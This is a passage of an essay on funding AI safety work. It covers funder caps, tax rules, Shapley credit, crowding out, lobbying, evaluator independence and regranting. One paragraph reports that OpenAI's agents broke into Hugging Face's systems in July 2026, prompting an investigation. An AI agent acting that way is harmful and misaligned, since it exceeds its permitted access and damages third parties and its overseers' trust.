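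The size of the match depends on the cap. Let c be the largest share of an organisation's funding that one funder may provide, F that funder's money and O everyone else's. When the funder gives the most the cap allows, F = c(F + O), so F = O × c/(1 − c). Each extra outside dollar therefore lets the capped funder give up to c/(1 − c) dollars more. That is $0.25 with a cap of 20%, $0.50 with a cap of one third, $1 with 50% and $2 with two thirds.

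A donor can count on the match only if the large funder is already at the cap and wants to give more, and the grantee has a good use for the money. If an organisation gets 30% of its income from Coefficient and the cap is 50%, an outside gift brings in no extra money from Coefficient. The same is true if another outside donor responds to the gift by giving less.

Even a real match does not double the good a donor does, because the large funder would otherwise have spent its money elsewhere. If a dollar does 100 units of good at the capped organisation and 80 at the large funder's next best grant, a one-to-one match makes the outside dollar worth 100 + (100 − 80) = 120 units. Coefficient estimates that it can usually offer outside donors opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. A one-to-one match could account for that on its own only if the capped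 organisation were 1.5–3 times as cost-effective as those marginal grants. Coefficient also counts projects that Good Ventures does not want to fund, and policy groups that benefit from having funders with particular political or national ties. It made the estimate in an appeal for new donors, so it had a reason to be optimistic.

### The public support test

US tax law also sets a looser limit. A charity that depends too heavily on a few private donors can lose its public charity status and become a private foundation, which has to follow stricter rules. According to the IRS page *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, the usual test requires at least a third of a charity's support over five years to come from the general public. Charities that fall short may qualify with as little as 10% if they show that they keep trying to attract public support.

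Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), a guide from a legal aid group, explains that a gift from a person, company or private foundation counts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. If that total is $10 million over the five years, no such donor can count for more than $200,000. A foundation could give about $6.87 million if many donors below the limit gave the other $3.13 million, because their gifts and $200,000 of the foundation's would make up the required third. At that point, each extra dollar from small donors lets the foundation give about $2.19 more.

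An organisation that received $5 million from each of two foundations would satisfy a rule that no funder should provide more than half of its funding, but it would fail the legal test. Only $200,000 of each grant would count as public support, so public support would be 4% of the total, too low even for the 10% alternative. A third or fourth large private donor would help only a little. Grants from governments and publicly supported charities generally count in full, and support from foreign governments can also count, according to an older IRS text. A small grant from a public charity may therefore help a US organisation more than its size suggests.

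Under the rules described in the IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011), a charity that passes the public support test one year keeps its status the next year even if it fails that year. It risks losing that status if it fails two years in a row. A small group that expects a very large gift in 2027 would still be wise to calculate its public support beforehand.

### Sharing the credit

When several donors make a project possible together, it is hard to say how much each one adds. The usual measure is counterfactual value, the difference each donor makes to the project. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argued for a different measure, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation.

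A donor's Shapley value is the average amount that the donor adds to the total value on joining, taken over every order in which the donors could join one at a time. For example, if a project is worth 100 and needs money from both Alice and Bob, whoever joins second adds 100 and whoever joins first adds nothing. Each of them joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50. If either donor could pay for the whole project, whoever joins first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each value is again 50.

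| | Counterfactual value of each donor | Shapley value of each donor |
|---|---|---|
| The project needs both donors | 100 | 50 |
| Either donor would be enough | 0 | 50 |

If a project worth 100 needs both of its two donors, each donor's counterfactual value is 100, so the values add up to 200. If either donor alone would be enough, each donor's counterfactual value is zero. Shapley values always add up to the project's total value. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Shapley values*, they also give equal credit to donors who contribute equally, and they do not depend on who gave first.

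Double counting can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a project worth 100 needs both donors, and each would have to give up something worth 60 to fund it. If each donor counts the full 100 as their own impact, both fund the project and together give up 120 to get 100. If each counts only their Shapley value of 50, neither funds it.

But once Bob has paid and can't get the money back, Alice should pay, because she can now get 100 by giving up 60. If she went by her Shapley value of 50, she would refuse, because 50 is less than 60. And if Bob is certain to fund a project that needs only one donor, Alice's money adds nothing, but she might still pay because her Shapley value is 50. The post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperative work. A reader replied that a donor choosing what to fund would do better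 to model the counterfactual more carefully, and for a single decision the reader is right. The Shapley value is more useful for agreeing in advance how to divide a cost, or for judging afterwards how much each of several funders achieved.

The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. In the table, donors get 50 each whether or not they are replaceable, which seems odd. If the grantee also counts and is essential to the project, the grantee and each donor get 33 when both donors are needed. When either donor would be enough, the grantee gets 67 and each donor 17. Counting the grantee therefore gives donors a smaller share when they are replaceable, as one would expect.

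Donors who consider only what the next dollar buys can also reward organisations for putting their best work at risk. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) warns against this in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. Suppose two groups each have a core programme worth 100 and a side project worth 20. Each activity costs $1 million, and each group can pay for only one itself. The careful group pays for its core programme, so the next million buys its side project. The careless group pays for its side project and then appeals for money to save its core programme. A donor who looks only at the next million will choose the careless group. Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF recommender three times, describes anyone who insists on being the funder of last resort as "defecting", and suggests giving some money for good work already done.

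The marginal calculation is still the best estimate of what one gift does if nobody changes their behaviour because of it, so a donor who gives once and anonymously can rely on it. A funder that gives every year teaches its grantees what it will pay for, and should also count that effect.

### Crowding out and seed money

Economists have studied displacement mostly by asking what happens to private giving when a government supports a charity. Simply comparing government grants with private donations is misleading, because events such as disasters lead both governments and donors to give more to the same charities. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tried to remove this bias statistically, using tax returns from 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002, mostly in social services and housing. They found that a $1,000 government grant reduced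 private donations by $727.

In their preferred analysis, for each $1,000 a charity received, donors responded to news of the grant by giving slightly more, about $45. The charity also cut its spending on fundraising by $137, which cost it $772 in donations. After the saving on fundraising, it was $410 better off. With other choices of which charities to include, reduced fundraising explained about 70% of the fall in donations instead of all of it.

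Andreoni's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (2019) reviewed this and later work. In Canada, grants reduced private giving by close to 100% of their value, and 64% of that reduction came from charities fundraising less. People who gave directly gave more, while income from events such as gala dinners fell. The earlier working paper, Andreoni and Payne's *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, found that gifts from individuals were largely unchanged and that part of the fall came from other charities giving less. Of the donors in these studies, those charities are the most like AI safety grantmakers, because they are also institutions deciding what to fund.

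Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith found contrary evidence in Britain when they examined more than 5,000 applications, made between 2002 and 2005, for National Lottery grants of over £60,000. A panel of citizens scored each application before the grants were decided, so the researchers could compare funded and unfunded charities with similar scores. Grants raised charities' total income and seem to have attracted other money, most clearly for charities with incomes below £1 million a year. The effect lasted well beyond the year of the award.

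The difference may come from what the money was for. Andreoni distinguishes a charity's yearly campaign, which usually stops once it has met its target, from a campaign to build something new. A grant to a yearly campaign often just leads the charity to ask fewer people for money. A new project may need a minimum sum before it can start, and nobody wants to give if they expect the others not to. One large early gift can reassure them, and it can also show that an informed donor thinks well of the project. Fundraisers commonly collect about 30% of the total from a few large donors before they announce a campaign.

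In 2002, the economists John List and David Lucking-Reiley tested how money already raised affects giving by asking 3,000 households to donate to a university campaign. Contributions were nearly six times as high when households were told that 67% of the target had been raised as when they were told 10%. A promise to refund the money if the campaign fell short raised contributions by 20%.

These numbers don't transfer directly to AI safety. Many donors in the American data would not have known about a charity's latest government grant. AI safety funders publish many of their grants, ask applicants about other income and share information, so they are much more likely to react directly to each other's grants. The fundraising effect probably applies to AI safety too, since a group that has filled its budget has little reason to write another proposal. A funder can ask applicants which other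 applications they would drop if they got the grant.

The closest figure from the field itself is a 2017 forecast by Open Philanthropy. It covered two years of support for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a community-building organisation with many donors who shared Open Philanthropy's aims. Open Philanthropy expected $3.125 million of the $5 million total to increase spending in 2017 and 2018. The remaining $1.875 million, or 37.5%, would partly replace money from other donors and partly go into reserves. On this forecast, displacement was therefore below 37.5%, at most about half the American estimate.

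Funders of AI safety also act as if their grants influence what others give. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI only $500,000 in 2016, partly because it feared that a larger grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. Nobody seems to have measured how much money such endorsements bring in. If several funders copy the first one, they may all repeat any mistake it made.

The lottery and seed-money studies are most relevant to new organisations that cannot start without a minimum budget. If a group needs $1 million and three funders are each waiting for another to give first, a donor with $200,000 may achieve more by committing it early and publicly than by offering to provide the last $200,000. The donor can promise the money on condition that the group raises the rest by a certain date, and spend it elsewhere if the group misses the deadline.

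## Grants that some funders cannot make

A grant displaces no other money if no other funder can make it. Tax law rules out some funders, and politics, a financial interest in an AI company or being foreign can rule out others. In the added-value formula, p falls towards zero only if every other interested funder faces such an obstacle, and the grant then adds nearly the whole value of the project. A project that Good Ventures avoids may still be able to get money from SFF and several private donors.

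### Lobbying and elections

Most philanthropic money for AI safety in the United States goes to 501(c)(3) charities. Donors can deduct these gifts from their taxable income, but the law limits how much the charities can lobby and bans them from supporting or opposing candidates. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby without limit, and can take part in campaigns as long as social welfare remains its primary purpose, but its donors get no deduction.

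The rules restrict funders as well as grantees. A private foundation can give to a 501(c)(4) group only for non-partisan work and must follow a monitoring procedure called expenditure responsibility, according to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most corporate matching schemes can give such groups little or nothing. The same is true of most donor-advised funds, which are accounts where people set money aside for charity and take the tax deduction immediately. The remaining funders are mainly individuals.

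The post argues that donors should therefore move money from research charities to political advocacy, because companies can ignore safety research unless legislation makes them use it, and hardly anyone is funding lobbying for such legislation. In 2025 the training programme MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) group, spent $310,000 on lobbying. Eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying that year.

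Comparing the companies' $105 million with one group's $310,000 exaggerates the gap between the two sides. The $105 million is everything the companies spent on federal lobbying, including on matters such as tax and competition law. On the safety side, another 501(c)(4) group, Public First Action, got $20 million from Anthropic alone. The industry side still has far more money, but we can learn little from its spending about what the next dollar would buy on the safety side.

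The lost deduction is easier to measure. From 2026, US donors cannot deduct gifts up to 0.5% of their income, and those in the top bracket save at most 35% of the rest in federal tax. If X is the gift that a top-bracket donor planned to make to a charity, the gift to a 501(c)(4) group that would cost the same is

X − 0.35 × (X − 0.005 × income)

A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity gets no deduction for the first $25,000 but saves $341,250 in tax on the other $975,000. For the same after-tax cost, the donor could give $658,750 to advocacy. Advocacy is then the better choice if a dollar of it does more than about 1.52 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity. State taxes can raise that threshold. A donor with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 gets no deduction in either case, so advocacy only has to do more good per dollar than the charity.

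Anthropic matches donations from its longer-serving staff three to one. If the match covers only charities, a dollar they give to advocacy would have to do more than four times as much good as a dollar received by a charity to be the better choice, even before accounting for tax.

One commenter objected that the choice between research and advocacy matters more than legal form. MIRI, Palisade Research and PauseAI's US branch are charities that do advocacy, and the commenter thought all of them, except perhaps MIRI, were short of money too, because most big funders dislike campaigns about extinction risk. The commenter's *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) had already rated campaigns to slow AI development above research on making AI systems safe. If these charities are short of money, donors can fund neglected advocacy and still keep their tax deduction. The post's author replied that the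 funding gap is widest for 501(c)(4) groups, because foundations can at least give to an advocacy charity if they want to. Neither gave figures for how much more money each group could use.

The post's author had searched a list of 158 Coefficient grants from 2025 for the word "policy" and found three. Another reader named five more policy-related grants of over $1 million, including one to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The author thought these all went to charities, in which case they don't bear on the point about lobbying. But the post also mentions that Coefficient gave $3 million in August 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) group, so it can evidently make such grants, though it seems to do so rarely.

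Lobbying is also hard to judge from outside. A reader of *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* complained that it was difficult to tell which groups were effective or most in need of money. The list includes the Secure AI Project, which wants gifts of any size because having many donors shows that it has broad support, and a foundation counts as only one donor however much it gives.

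Money does not buy access directly, either. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* points out that companies can hire former congressional staff as lobbyists, while advocacy groups have to earn their meetings through persistence and credibility. However, a commenter on the 2026 post with five or six years of lobbying experience in Britain said they could find almost no AI safety jobs to apply for. That is only one case, but it suggests that more funding could create jobs for some experienced people.

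Individuals have an even clearer advantage in elections. Only US citizens and permanent residents can give to candidates for federal office, and for the 2026 elections each could give a candidate at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. A billionaire who wanted a candidate to have $700,000 in direct donations had to find at least 99 other donors. The limits reset for 2028.

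Candidates can spend such gifts on whatever they think will help most, such as staff or rallies. A super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, cannot coordinate with the candidates it supports, and much of its money goes to salaries, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, estimates that gifts to politicians and political committees do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. The 2026 post repeats this estimate, which its writer had not checked. Neither kind of gift is tax-deductible, and readers corrected Transformer on this point.

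Candidates must disclose their donors, which can be awkward for anyone who may later want a government job. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) suggested that people planning to give Democrats less than $1,000 consider giving either nothing or more than $1,000. That makes sense if most of the harm to a donor's career comes from being listed as a donor at all.

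501(c)(4) groups can keep their donors secret, which is uncomfortable for a movement that wants AI companies to be more open. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without revealing where the money came from.

### Politics and reputation

A funder may be legally free to make a grant and still decide that its drawbacks are too great. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and would not enter new ones by default. *An update from Good Ventures* gives one example from AI. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

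Dustin Moskovitz said in the discussion that money was not the main constraint. Every area took energy to think about and defend, and that was harder to do without conviction. He worried about retribution for the couple's national political work but believed in that work enough to continue. Insect welfare had never convinced him in the same way, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take over. His reasoning resembles Ricardo's account of comparative advantage, because the grants, though small, used up attention that he valued more highly elsewhere.

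The most disputed limit is on funding right-leaning work in the United States. In late 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes* said that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and that the boundaries were fuzzy. In January 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that Open Philanthropy had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. Commenters on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* disagreed about whether the limit had ever been a strict rule.

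According to lukeprog, the limit should make little practical difference, because other donors had millions of dollars available for this work, perhaps tens of millions, and staff had spent years looking for right-of-centre projects with only a few successes. A critic replied that the outside donors turned down most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended to them, and that founders have little reason to start a group that the field's largest funder won't support. If the critic is right, the limit is partly responsible for the lack of good projects. Counting the proposals received can't settle this, because the count leaves out groups that were never founded.

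The limit has since loosened. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case. Donors still using the 2024 list may be trying to fill gaps that no longer exist, which they can check with Coefficient.

Even if Good Ventures were willing to fund everything, some policy groups would be better off with other donors. A congressional office is more likely to listen to a conservative group if the group's funders are conservative. Coefficient Giving accepts this, and describes money as less interchangeable in policy work than in delivering services, because a group's funders affect its influence.

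The formula for late payments also covers this case. If D is what the project would be worth with an unsuitable funder, a suitable donor adds V − pD + pW. Suppose V is 100, p is 0.7, W is 60, and association with the unsuitable funder reduces the project's value to D = 70. The suitable donor then adds 100 − 49 + 42 = 93, compared with 72 if the funder's identity made no difference. If D fell below 60, the unsuitable funder would do better to spend its money elsewhere, so p should be zero.

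A prominent donor can also harm the recipient. According to the 2026 advocacy post, support from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, almost certainly hurt Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in 2022.

Publishing every grant also makes it difficult for a fund to support confidential or riskier projects. Longview runs private funds for people giving over $100,000 and sends reports on them only to donors. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that this lets the funds support such projects.

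### Independence from AI companies

METR, a non-profit, tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and studies whether developers could lose control of them. It accepts no money from AI companies. METR states on its website that it also refuses gifts made by employees of the leading AI companies, or at their direction. Barnes had written earlier, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, provided that such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

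The stricter rule excludes many of the people most likely to give. According to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has written that its employees could be a major source of donations to the kinds of non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. But Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A reviewer is harder to call independent the more it depends on staff donations, even if each donor means well.

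Donors without ties to AI companies therefore have an advantage in funding evaluators. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026, so a new donor should ask what METR could do with more money, or look for a smaller evaluator with the same rule.

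METR still depends on AI companies in other ways. They give it access to their models and a large amount of free usage, and several of its staff used to work for them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has questioned METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

The dispute that Protos covered is about a less direct link. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient. Protos reported the allegation without checking it. Forbes had put the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $12 billion at the listing valuation. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient, though METR doesn't say the list is complete.

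Moskovitz replied that the couple's foundation holds all the shares and that they bring the couple no personal benefit. Cari Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that they had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". This removes the private gain, but a foundation that holds Anthropic stock can give away more if the company does well, so it still has an interest in the company's success.

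Coefficient has promised a malaria charity future equity from its own AI and biosecurity investments, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This at least keeps the proceeds away from the groups that assess AI companies.

An investigation at OpenAI shows how closely these interests overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) pointed out that much of the next money for such work will come from shares in the AI companies. If those shares crashed, the budget for checking the companies would shrink too, perhaps when they had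 most reason to cut corners. Money from outside the industry is useful for this reason as well as for its independence.

Some people also worry that gifts from AI company staff will bias the whole field. Transformer said it was reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI would receive little money from sales of Anthropic stock. It also quoted a forum user who expected donors in the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Even if every donor acts in good faith, the field's priorities will change if staff gifts double the budgets of groups whose work doesn't slow AI companies down and leave other groups' budgets unchanged.

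The early evidence is mixed. Before the 2026 midterms, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees gave money directly to candidates who want to regulate their employers, including Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. But supporting regulation is easier than supporting a halt to development, especially for employees of Anthropic, which has itself given money to a group that lobbies for safety laws.

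Both kinds of donor could specialise. If an Anthropic employee and a surgeon are each willing to support METR and a university research group, the employee should fund the university group and leave METR to the surgeon. They shouldn't make it a formal swap, in which the surgeon gives to METR because the employee asked, since METR could fairly regard that gift as directed by the employee.

### Local money

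The source of a group's funding matters to governments abroad, as it does to conservatives in Washington. Coefficient Giving gives the example of groups working on European policy, which benefit from having identifiably European funders. An official in Brussels may wonder why an American foundation is paying for advice on European law. But local donors have been slow to appear, so even groups outside the United States often seek money from the same few funders.

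In 2026 Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, asked for proposals on how "middle powers" could make AI development safer. They expected to give around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Applications closed on 23 October, and the last applicants should have a decision by about 18 December.

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* discusses countries such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Canada, as well as the EU. The United States and China will almost certainly build the most powerful systems first, but other countries control parts of the chip supply chain and could provide independent evaluators. They could also help verify an agreement between the United States and China, since the two may not trust each other's inspectors. The EU passed the first binding rules aimed at the leading AI companies, and Britain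 set up the first AI safety institute.

The call is small compared with Coefficient's AI grantmaking, but a few grants of this size could matter a lot in a country where only a handful of people work on the subject. It only partly solves the problem of local funding, because a group in Tokyo that takes Swiss money still has a foreign funder. The judgement behind it also isn't entirely new, since Julian Hazell, one of the two people who drafted it, had worked as a grantmaker at Coefficient.

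Grants to Chinese groups face the tightest restrictions. Since 2017, a foreign foundation that wants to work in mainland China has had to register with the police and find an official sponsor, or run temporary projects through a Chinese partner. American politicians may also object to a US foundation that pays for AI research in China. A Chinese donor avoids both problems, but there is little public information about who funds AI safety work there.

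Foreign donors who pay no US tax have one advantage in funding American advocacy, because they don't lose a US tax deduction when they give to a 501(c)(4) group instead of a charity. But US law bars foreigners from paying for election campaigns, and opponents could easily attack a lobbying group for relying on foreign money.

### Donors with few restrictions

The different restrictions leave each kind of donor with a different set of options.

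| Donor | 501(c)(4) lobbying group | US federal candidate | Evaluator with METR's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US private foundation | Non-partisan work only, with extra monitoring | No | Yes, unless it belongs to an AI company |
| US citizen with no ties to AI companies | Yes, without a deduction | Yes, up to the limit | Yes |
| US citizen employed by a leading AI company | Yes, without a deduction | Yes, up to the limit | No |
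| Foreign donor with no ties to AI companies | Yes, but not for elections | No | Yes |

Some people in the field call donors "unhobbled" if they accept none of the usual restrictions. These donors give up the tax deduction, tolerate public criticism, support risky projects and decide quickly. Some argue that they can do far more good than large funders, especially before the Anthropic money arrives, because they can start projects that large funders will later expand. They can also publicly back a campaign, which may persuade other donors to join it.

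The advice is sound for someone in the table's second row who has a neglected project in mind. But few donors have all these freedoms. The 2026 advocacy post claims that individuals face neither the legal nor the reputational limits of institutions, but that is untrue of an Anthropic engineer who wants to support METR, or a German who wants to support a candidate for Congress. Someone who hopes to work in government also has a reputation to protect.

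A donor who is free of these restrictions may still lack good judgement. Some of large funders' caution protects the whole field, because a careless campaign can make politicians less willing to listen to the next group. Donors can take advice on this without giving up their legal advantages. A donor who follows Longview's recommendations relies on Longview to judge which projects are best, but can still make grants that a foundation can't. Donors lose that freedom if they give through a pooled charitable fund, because the fund's restrictions then apply to their money.

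### Coefficient's estimate of 2 to 5 times

The 2–5 times figure, dated 2 October 2025, compares the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends to outside donors with Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It is the only published estimate of how much an unrestricted donor in AI safety benefits from these restrictions.

Besides pointing to the projects that Good Ventures declines and the groups that need other funders, Coefficient argued that new funders may spot things it has missed and that AI safety as a whole has too little money. Outsiders can't check Coefficient's cost-effectiveness figure because it did not publish a calculation, a list of the recommended grants or a definition of the term.

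These reasons don't all support the figure equally. Declined projects and groups that need other funders explain why an outside donor's money might be worth more than Good Ventures'. A general shortage doesn't, because it makes Good Ventures' marginal grant more valuable too. New funders may well find projects that Coefficient has missed, and Coefficient admits it was slow to see the growing value of technical safety research, which the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting. But Coefficient can't recommend a project it has overlooked, so missed projects can't explain the quality of its recommendations.

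Part of the ratio may come from comparing the best grants on one list with the last grants on another. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant does 100 units of good per dollar. The projects it can't fund could use $100 million, with the first $20 million doing 500 units per dollar, the next $20 million doing 400, and so on down to 100. The first outside donor would do five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. Once outside donors have given $60 million, the next one would do only twice as much, and after $80 million there would be no advantage left. An estimate like Coefficient's is therefore of little use unless we know how much outside money it applies to.

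Good Ventures' decision to consider more right-of-centre work became public only the day before Coefficient made the estimate. If the estimate doesn't allow for that decision, it is probably too high, because Good Ventures may now consider funding some of the best blocked projects.

Outside money has also grown. Berger reported that the amount Coefficient directed across all causes from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. Longview's running total for AI tripled in the first half of 2026. If the new money went to the best blocked projects first, the remaining ones should be less valuable.

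But Good Ventures is also spending more, which pushes the ratio the other way. In October 2025 Coefficient estimated that climate philanthropy was $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies philanthropists gave roughly $450–750 million in total to AI safety in 2024. Good Ventures alone was expecting to give about $1 billion in 2026. Some of the increase went to groups it already knew. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient to the research group in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025.

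More money usually means that the last grant does less good. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, made this point about global health, where Good Ventures is also giving more. This may not have happened in AI safety, where the number of good projects may have grown as fast as the money and a shortage of grantmakers has kept some of the money unspent. But if Good Ventures' marginal grant has dropped from 100 units of good to 80, an outside grant that does 200 would now look 2.5 times as good as Good Ventures' instead of twice as good, even though the outside donor achieves the same as before.

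The best evidence that outside donors still have an advantage comes from lukeprog, who wrote in May 2026 that money from other sources was still scarcer than Coefficient's. He said good groups had funding gaps partly because they were trying to diversify their funders. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* mentions that Coefficient and Longview had both assessed the research group and were recommending it to other donors, though it doesn't give a ratio.

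An advantage of two times or more is plausible for a conservative policy group that Good Ventures has declined to fund and that few other donors know about, but much less likely for a research charity that already gets most of the money it needs from Coefficient. A donor who receives a recommendation can ask why Good Ventures isn't paying, how much outside money Coefficient expects the group to raise, and which grant it is using for comparison. Coefficient could answer the same questions publicly for a few past grants without naming the groups.

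The advantage will probably shrink faster for some grantees than for others once Anthropic's staff can give freely. A research charity that only needs a second large donor may find one by the summer of 2027, but an evaluator that refuses money from Anthropic's staff will still need other funders.

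## Finding people and projects that other funders have not seen

A project may also lack funders because none of them has heard of it. No law or policy prevents them from funding it, so p in the added-value formula stays low only until another funder finds out about it. The advantage belongs to whoever has the information, which for new projects is mostly about people, such as whether someone with no published record can do what they propose.

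### A first grant and what followed

In 2023 the researcher Jesse Hoogland wanted six months to find out whether developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains, was worth pursuing as safety research. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had mentored Hoogland at MATS and was a regrantor for Manifund, an online funding platform that opened that year. Manifund's regrantors are experts who each get a budget of $50,000 to $400,000 to grant at their own discretion. Hubinger and three other regrantors gave Hoogland's team $143,200.

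Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes Hubinger's funding of Hoogland as the sort of case regranting is best at. Any donor could have known that Hubinger did good work. But Hubinger had worked with Hoogland and knew that Hoogland's next project was worth backing, and a regranting budget let him fund it.

The team became an organisation called Timaeus. SFF gave it $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient gave it $3.5 million in two grants in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation with $160 million from Coefficient.

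Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the first grant, of $143,200, as if it had been an investment in a start-up. The post credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's money, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that 53-fold return, the grant would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting to date.

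That figure measures how much later funders gave, which is a poor guide to how much good the research did. It also depends heavily on Manifund's own guess of 20%. At 5%, the return would be about 13-fold and the first grant would be worth $1.9 million. Manifund also chose this grant as an example because it turned out well.

Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found other funding without the regrantors' early money. If p is close to 1 and the other money would have come later, the formula for late payments becomes roughly V − D + W, so the regrantors get credit for the months they saved and for whatever the other funder did with the money it kept. Hoogland says the grant let the team start months earlier, and that later funders could see who was backing the work because Manifund publishes its grants. If he is right that this visibility helped Timaeus get funding from SFF, p was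 lower than it looked.

Richardson's other examples are smaller. Hubinger and another regrantor gave $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that two people had been running part-time on $35,000 a year. Philanthropists were wary of China, partly for political reasons and partly because they knew little about it. ChinaTalk's readership grew from 26,000 to 51,000, and its team to six.

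In the third case, two regrantors gave $9,000 for an updated survey of AI safety research. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff noticed the proposal in a forum post and added $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. The survey came out in December 2024 and got about half as many reader votes as the previous one. One of the two regrantors later had a lower opinion of the grant than Richardson did.

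### Where a large funder loses time or interest

At a large funder, a proposal like Hoogland's first has to reach a grantmaker, and Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. The grantmaker then has to find time to investigate it and write a recommendation that senior staff will accept. Senior staff have many other duties, so a grant that looks obvious to a specialist can still need a long explanation.

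Julian Hazell, who worked on Coefficient's AI governance team for two and a half years until early 2026, regularly saw the team turn down proposals that looked good enough to fund, or leave them in the queue too long, because nobody had time to assess them properly. lukeprog told Scott Alexander that Coefficient also couldn't look into new claims of room for more funding from every existing grantee every few months.

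Funders are most likely to pass over small grants, because checking a founder's references takes about as long for $50,000 as for $5 million. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the two Coefficient funds that cover AI list 232 grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. But Coefficient does fund small projects. Its smallest grants are around $12,000, and in 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS.

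In September 2026, in line with Ricardo's argument, Coefficient handed over its grants programme for people changing careers, and money to support it, to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. BlueDot's separate "rapid grants" programme had made 1,181 grants by November, averaging about $3,000. A new Coefficient grantmaker awards at least $15,000 an hour on average, and at that rate could spend only 12 minutes on each grant of that size, less than the 15 or so minutes applicants need to fill in the form.

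### Six ways of looking

The figures below come mostly from Manifund's bulletin of November 2026. Averages are totals divided by the number of grants or projects.

| Method | Example | Size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open applications | BlueDot rapid grants | Up to $20,000, average $3,000 | 5 days on average |
| Open applications | Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer |
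| Request for proposals | Coefficient, for training and events | Varies | Within 3 months |
| Recruiting founders | Coefficient's Project Tailwind | $200,000 to over $200 million | Not published |
| Regranting | Manifund (all donations) | Up to $500,000, average $41,000 | Can be days |
| Speculation grants | SFF | Budgets of $400,000–500,000 a person | Faster than the main round |
| Scored round | SFF main round, 2026 | Average $550,000 | Just over 5 months |

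An open application form is the only one of these methods that lets a stranger propose something the funder never thought of. The Long-Term Future Fund took open applications from 2017 and made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, or an average of about $42,000. It closed in August 2026. EA Funds, which ran it, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, and expects a meaningful share of the new fund's best grants to be for work it "wouldn't have known to solicit". The new fund started with about $1 million and had not published any grants by November.

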